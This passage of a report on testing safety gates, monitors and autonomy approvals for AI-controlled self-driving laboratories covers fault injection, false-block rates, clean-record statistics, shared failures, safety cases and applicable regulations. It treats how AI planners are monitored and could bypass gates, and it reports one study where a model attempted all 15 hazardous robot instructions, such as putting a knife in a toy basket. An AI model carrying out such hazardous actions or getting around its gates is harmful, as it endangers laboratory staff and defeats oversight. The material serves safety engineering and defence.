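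The violation rate depends heavily on how hard the test is. If staff had injected only four faults, the same safeguards would probably have had a violation rate of about 0.25% without being any safer. A gate that blocks everything would have a perfect interception rate but would prevent every experiment. Zhang and colleagues therefore want reports of accident-free operation to include the range of challenges and the interception rate. They also ask for the duration of violations, because otherwise one second above a limit would count the same as one hour.

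The time to a safe state includes the delay before a person or monitor detects the fault. If a thermometer's reading gets stuck at 12:00:00, the monitor detects the fault at 12:00:05 and the hot block keeps warming the flask until 12:03:00, the time to a safe state is three minutes. Staff should record the slowest response as well as the average, since one slow response may be enough to cause an accident.

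An injected fault does not always create the intended danger. *EAST* (2026) injected faults into 1,600 simulated runs of robot-control software. The software broke a safety requirement in 699 runs. In another 531, the danger arose and the software broke no requirement. In the remaining 370, the danger never arose. Counting those 370 runs as passes would give a pass rate of 56%, while leaving them out gives 43%. *EAST* also ran controls without a fault, which produced no false reports of a safety problem.

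Some comparisons require turning the gate off to measure its effect. Zhang and colleagues restrict this to simulation or to risk-assessed tests with simulated equipment, and they keep the physical interlocks on. They also want laboratories to choose the pass marks before seeing any results and to include failed and aborted runs in the totals. Otherwise, a laboratory could improve its score by excluding its worst runs afterwards.

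### What Zhang and colleagues have built

L3-Bench has no published results yet. The October 2026 paper describes a larger system, of which only the basic control software exists.

| Component | What exists | What is still to come |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSDL, the control software | Control engine, device connections and a log of commands and events | Tests that replay a whole run |
| Common descriptions of devices and runs | A proposed format | Full checks of validity and compatibility |
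| LAM, the AI model meant to control robots and instruments | A design and a training objective | A trained model and experiments |
| Digital twin and its library of objects | A specification | Released files and a validated inventory |
| Safe-SDL runtime gate | A design with rules and pseudocode | Systematic tests on hardware |
| L3-Bench | Measures, scenarios and test procedure | Full results |

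A laboratory can use the test plan now but cannot cite it as evidence that the gate works. Even good L3-Bench results would not cover every hazard. Zhang and colleagues say that chemical, pressure and biosafety hazards outside the written rules need separate controls and human approval.

### Why most blocked proposals may be safe

If hazardous proposals are rare, even an accurate gate will block more safe proposals than hazardous ones. Suppose a planner makes 10,000 proposals, 100 of them hazardous, and the gate has a 95% interception rate and a 5% false-block rate. The gate will block 95 hazardous proposals and 495 safe ones.

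| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous proposals | 95 | 5 |
| Safe proposals | 495 | 9,405 |

The gate blocks 590 proposals, and only 16% of them are hazardous. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the work takes about 49 hours, including 41 spent on safe proposals. The reviewer will soon learn that most blocked proposals are safe. If that expectation leads the reviewer to release 10% of the hazardous proposals the gate caught, the number of hazardous proposals that run will rise from the 5 the gate missed to about 15.

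*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* provides a real example of the same effect. Its detector found an estimated 84% of the spoiled runs, but only 26% of the runs it flagged were spoiled. A cruder rule flagged any run where an object moved faster than 1 metre per second. This caught 43% of all runs, of which about one in ten were spoiled.

Reducing false blocks helps reviewers much more than catching a few extra hazards. With a false-block rate of 1%, the illustrative gate would wrongly block 99 proposals, and about half of all its blocks would be correct. Raising the interception rate from 95% to 99% instead would prevent four more hazardous runs, but 83% of blocks would still be false. A planner that proposes fewer hazardous runs can increase the share of false blocks. If only 10 of the 10,000 proposals were hazardous, about 98% of the original gate's blocks would be false.

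Staff can measure whether reviewers are still paying attention by including some proposals known to be hazardous, which the equipment is set to reject whatever the reviewer decides. They should also measure false blocks under unusual conditions. In the simulated distillation tests described earlier, the gate blocked none of 120 decisions at the normal operating point, but *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* reports 23 and 25 blocks out of 120 at two other operating points. The gate is known to have blocked one legitimate recovery, so someone would need to examine those blocks before calling them all correct.

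### How much a clean record shows

If a safeguard fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible, statisticians often set this chance to 5% and solve for p. The answer is close to 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
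| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A safeguard that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time. Therefore, 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is as low as 1 in 10,000.

A gate that makes no errors in a small test may still have a high error rate. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to control a small robot arm. Without a separate check, the model attempted all 15 hazardous instructions, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. Grover then added a check that asks the model, before the first movement, whether it would carry out the instruction. The check would have stopped all 15 hazardous instructions, and it flagged none of 15 harmless ones. The result is promising, but the true miss and false-block rates could each be as high as 18%. The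 evidence is weaker still because the hazardous trials were repeats of only three tasks.

### Extending autonomy after a clean record

*Safe-SDL* defines six levels of autonomy. At Level 0, people control everything and the AI only advises. At Level 2, the AI runs experiments while a person watches continuously. At Level 3, it works within strict limits with a person on standby. Level 5 is full independence, which *Safe-SDL* describes as out of reach for now. The paper proposes moving a laboratory from Level 2 to Level 3 after it has completed enough incident-free operations, typically hundreds, to validate its safety claims statistically.

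It is better to base approval on performance than on a date, but hundreds of operations are too few when the hazards are serious. After 300 operations without an incident, the incident rate could still be 1%. A laboratory that performs 50 operations a night could then average one incident every two nights. That may be acceptable for spilled tubes of salt water, but not for fires.

The record is even less informative about the gate. If 1% of proposals are hazardous, 300 operations will include only about three hazards. A gate that stopped all three could still have a miss rate of up to 63%. Staff would learn much more by injecting 300 hazards, as long as these resemble the ones the laboratory will face.

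At Level 2, the person watching can stop an arm before it hits something, and the operation may still be recorded as a success. At Level 3, that person may be at home, so staff deciding whether the laboratory can run alone should count any operation that needed help as a failure.

Staff must also decide in advance how many trials to run. If they restart the count after each failure, even a laboratory with a 1% failure rate will eventually complete 300 operations in a row without a failure, after about 1,900 attempts on average. Restarting the count is fair only after a change that fixes the cause, and the approver should still see the earlier failures.

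For a hazard such as a burst vessel, no practical number of incident-free runs would be enough to justify unattended operation, so approval has to be based on the laboratory's design and on tests of each relief device and interlock.

An approval should also define any level it uses, because the scales differ. On the scale Tobias and Wahab describe, a self-driving laboratory must reach at least Level 3, which means it completes cycles of experiments and needs people only when something unusual happens. A system from 1988 that optimised reactions already met this definition. In L3-Bench, Level 3 means adapting to measurements during an experiment. Those two scales describe what a laboratory can do, whereas *Safe-SDL*'s describes how closely people supervise it. An approval that specifies only "Level 3" could therefore authorise much more than the approver intended. An approval is clearer if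 it states what may run, for how long, and how quickly a person can reach the equipment.

### When safeguards fail together

If a gate and a runtime monitor each miss 1% of hazards and their failures are independent, both miss one hazard in 10,000 (1% × 1%).

Now suppose that 10% of each safeguard's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as a wrong label or a faulty thermometer. These shared causes alone make both fail in 0.1% of cases. Independent failures add (0.9%)², or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.108%, or roughly 1 in 1,000, so a fairly small overlap makes joint failure about ten times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent. A third safeguard that relies on the same label would barely help, because a wrong label would defeat it too. Reducing the shared causes from 10% to 1% of misses would help much more, lowering the rate to about 1 in 5,000.

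*Safe-SDL* describes its planning checks, simulation and equipment controls as independent layers of protection. Running the equipment controls on dedicated hardware removes some shared causes of failure, such as a crash of the main computer. But the limit check, the digital twin and the barrier function may still depend on the same thermometer.

To find shared causes of failure, staff should inject one fault at a time and record what every safeguard does, even after one has caught the fault. In 300 tests of the illustrative pair, independent failures would produce only 0.03 joint misses on average, so even one would be a strong sign of a shared cause. Staff should also test each safeguard with the others turned off, in simulation if necessary. Wattoo and colleagues left the devices' built-in protections on while they tested RABIT, which was sensible for safety but makes it harder to tell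 how much RABIT contributed.

### Writing a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a particular operation is safe enough. It links each hazard to the safeguards against it, the evidence that those safeguards work and the risk that remains. The illustrative extract below is for running the ethyl acetate campaign overnight. Its figures for remaining risk come from the formula for clean trials.

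| Hazard | Safeguards | Evidence | What could undermine it | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mixture overheats | Heating limit, monitor, separate heater cut-out | Calorimetry; 300 injected heater and sensor faults, none missed | A new catalyst batch; heat left in the block | Up to 1% of such faults missed; at most 8.0 mL of liquid in the flask |
| Someone loads the wrong bottle | Barcode scan, weight check | 60 swapped bottles, all detected | A refilled bottle with its old label | Up to 5% of swaps missed |
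| The cooling water stops | Flow sensor, heater interlock | 100 forced stops, heater off each time | A sensor stuck at "flowing" | Up to 3% of stops missed |
| The planner bypasses the gate | Device drivers on a separate computer | Attempts to connect directly all failed | Someone gives the planner a password | No meaningful rate |

The column on what could undermine the evidence matters most for later decisions because it lists the assumptions that staff have to keep true. In Ren and colleagues' PUDA system, for example, much of the protection depends on the agent being unable to rewrite device drivers during a run. A safety case for PUDA would have to state this assumption and include an attempt to break it. Similarly, a laboratory using *La Agente Óptima* would rely on the technician to inspect the set-up properly before confirming it.

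Each row also needs a person responsible for it. *Safe-SDL* suggests dividing responsibility by layer, with scientists responsible for the purpose of the research, safety engineers and compliance officers for the limits, and equipment suppliers and integrators for the hardware. Someone also has to be responsible for the whole system, since a shared failure may affect all three layers. That person decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and signs the approval.

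A common objection is that safety cases encourage people to collect evidence for a decision they have already made. This has happened in aviation. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined its safety case. A laboratory can reduce this risk by paying someone outside the project to look for reasons the safety case is wrong and giving them time to run tests.

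### When to reduce autonomy or repeat the approval

In *Safe-SDL*'s scheme, a safety incident or a broken limit automatically returns the laboratory to a lower level. It can move up again only after staff have found the cause and checked that the correction works. The laboratory should also move down when a safeguard misses an injected fault, someone disables a sensor, or two safeguards turn out to share a weakness. These events invalidate the evidence behind the approval, even if nobody has been hurt.

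The laboratory can limit the reduction to the affected work. If the flow sensor fails its test, the laboratory might require a person to be present for heated reactions but let the analyser keep running overnight. A run in progress should go to its chosen safe state or continue under supervision.

Automatic reductions may discourage staff from reporting near misses if each report means losing a week of experiments. *Safe-SDL* recommends encouraging such reports and using them to learn, not to assign blame. A reasonable compromise is to investigate each near miss quickly and impose a reduction only if the investigation finds that a safeguard failed or an assumption was false.

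When the laboratory changes, staff should repeat the tests that the change affects. A new planner model may make different mistakes, so staff should test the gates on a fresh set of proposals, but they do not need to retest the speed of the heater cut-out, which the planner does not affect. A new thermometer requires new sensor tests and a new estimate of the reading error. A larger flask requires new heat calculations and another period of limited operation. If staff cannot tell which parts of the safety case a change affects, they should repeat the whole approval.

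### The rules that apply

A safety case does not replace legal duties. The table lists the main rules on chemicals, biological agents and machinery in three jurisdictions as of October 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Rule | Date | Main relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OSHA laboratory standard, 29 CFR 1910.1450 | 1990 | Requires a written chemical hygiene plan and a review at least once a year |
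| United States | Select agent regulations, 42 CFR Part 73 | 2005 | Require registration and security for listed pathogens and toxins, and government approval for certain experiments |
| European Union | Chemical Agents Directive 98/24/EC | 1998 | Requires a risk assessment before new work with hazardous chemicals begins |
| European Union | Biological Agents Directive 2000/54/EC | 2000 | Requires risk assessment and suitable containment |
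| European Union | Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | Applies until 19 January 2027 | Sets safety requirements for machinery placed on the market or put into service |
| European Union | Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Replaces the directive and adds rules for some safety components that use machine learning |
| Great Britain | COSHH and DSEAR regulations | 2002 | Require risk assessments for hazardous substances and for fire and explosion risks |

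The EU directives on chemical and biological agents take effect through national laws, which may be stricter. The machinery rules exempt machines specially designed and built for research and intended for temporary laboratory use. A commercial robot that stays in the laboratory for years is unlikely to qualify for this exemption. A laboratory that joins several machines into one system may take on the legal duties of a manufacturer, even if it bought every part.

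From January 2027, the new Machinery Regulation will require an outside body to assess certain safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning. A conventional heater cut-out would not fall into that category, which is another practical reason to keep AI out of the last layer of protection.

Functional-safety standards describe how to design and test safeguards such as interlocks. They are usually voluntary unless a law, contract or insurer requires them. IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) covers electronic and programmable safety systems in general. ISO 13849-1 (2023) covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, ISO 10218 (2025) covers industrial robots, and IEC 61010-2-081 (2019) covers automatic laboratory equipment.

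IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how often they fail when needed. For a function that rarely has to act, safety integrity level 2 means failing on average between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands. The 300 clean trials discussed above would barely support the weaker end of that range. The standard also requires evidence about the design, components and development process, and includes methods for estimating shared failures.

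*Safe-SDL* proposes turning legal requirements into operating limits that software can enforce, such as a maximum quantity of flammable liquid. This works for rules with a number or a list, but works badly for duties such as training staff, consulting a safety committee or judging whether a risk assessment is still adequate. For example, the OSHA standard requires the chemical hygiene plan to identify operations that need the employer's approval before they start. Software can refuse to start an unattended reaction without that approval, but the employer still has to decide which reactions need it.
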